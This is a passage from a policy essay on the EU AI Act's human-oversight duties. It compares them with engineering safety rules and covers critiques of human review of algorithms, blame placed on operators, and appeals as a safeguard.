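These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the Act's listed uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

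The same regulation requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers the earlier question of which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under this draft, a company can't escape the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could add a reviewer who approves everything and avoid the rules meant to make the review work.

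### Time, workload and tested detection

Articles 14 and 26 contain none of the numbers that engineers use to decide whether a person can do the job.

| Rule or practice | Time allowed | Workload limit | Required detection rate in tests | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-of-protection analysis | Usually at least 10 minutes | None in general | None; analysts usually assume 90% | Other safeguards must be good enough |
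| 30-minute rule | 30 minutes | None | None | Automatic systems keep the reactor safe |
| IEC 62682 | No general figure | About 6 to 12 alarms an hour | None | Outside its scope |
| UN Regulation 157 | Normally at least 10 seconds | None | None | The car stops |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | None | None | No automatic action required |

The engineering rules don't require a tested detection rate either, but they limit how much depends on the person. A plant's operator can ordinarily be credited with catching at most 90% of failures, and a car under Regulation 157 has to stop if its driver is asleep. The AI Act has no such limit on the credit a provider may claim for an overseer.

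In the Act's defence, no single number would suit both a recruiter with a week to read an application and a technician with a minute to stop a machine. The Act's other requirements also tell providers to reduce risks through design where they can, and Article 14 oversight is aimed in particular at the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. European product laws often state a general aim and leave the details to technical standards, so standards may still supply the numbers that the articles lack.

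A draft standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), may supply some of the details. The German standards body published it in August, with clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and bringing a system to a safe state. It treats continuous monitoring, responding to alerts and reviewing afterwards as separate kinds of oversight. DIN accepted public comments until 7 October, so the text may still change. A clause on reaction time will be much more useful if it requires providers to measure how long overseers take, rather than only record an estimate.

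The draft also has a clause on cases where a person can't intervene in real time. These cases are more common than they might seem, because an AI system used as an automatic protection can itself count as high-risk. Suppose a gas company uses AI to close a valve when it predicts a dangerous surge. If the valve has to close within half a second, nobody has time to approve it. A person could still test the system, review its decisions afterwards and take it out of service.

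Regulators will have to judge whether oversight is "effective" without an agreed test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily do this. An inspector can check in a few minutes that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, but has to test staff with planted failures to find out whether they would press the button in time.

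### Flawed systems and blamed operators

Ben Green went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm for deciding who gets a welfare payment by saying that an official makes the final decision, but the people it assesses are no better protected if the official nearly always follows the algorithm.

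Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could examine both before the agency went ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to count the human as a safeguard, as layer-of-protection analysis does. It would also be slow and expensive, and in the meantime the agency might keep using unaided human judgement, which can be worse than a flawed algorithm.

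The human supervisor may also take the blame when an automated system fails. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*. She argued that the human nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After Uber's experimental car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although the NTSB found that the company failed to address its drivers' complacency.

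Sometimes the nearest human deserves much of the blame. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and travelling about 27 mph over the limit. But the NTSB also named Ford's design as a contributing factor because it allowed such speeds in a work zone, and punishing the driver would not have changed that design. As a rough test for other cases, Johnsen and Park suggest not blaming operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation.

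Defenders of human authority can accept all this and still want a person to be able to overrule the machine. Gaube and colleagues count judging justice and fairness as part of oversight, along with finding errors. A system may perfectly apply a rule that is unfair to the person affected. People also have an interest in getting reasons from someone who can change the decision, and the EU's data protection law already gives them a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. An official who is accountable for a decision can explain it and change it even if they are poor at spotting rare failures.

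Appeals also make the official's task easier, because the person affected points out the error. Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses loans to 50 people. If 20 of them appeal and an official corrects 18 of those decisions, the appeals repair 36% of the errors without anyone watching for rare failures. The official needs enough time and authority to overrule the machine, or Green's criticism applies to appeals too. The 30 people who didn't appeal still have no loan, so the bank still has to find and fix the fault in its system. Appeals also only work when someone can reverse the harm, so they can't protect a pedestrian from being hit by a car.
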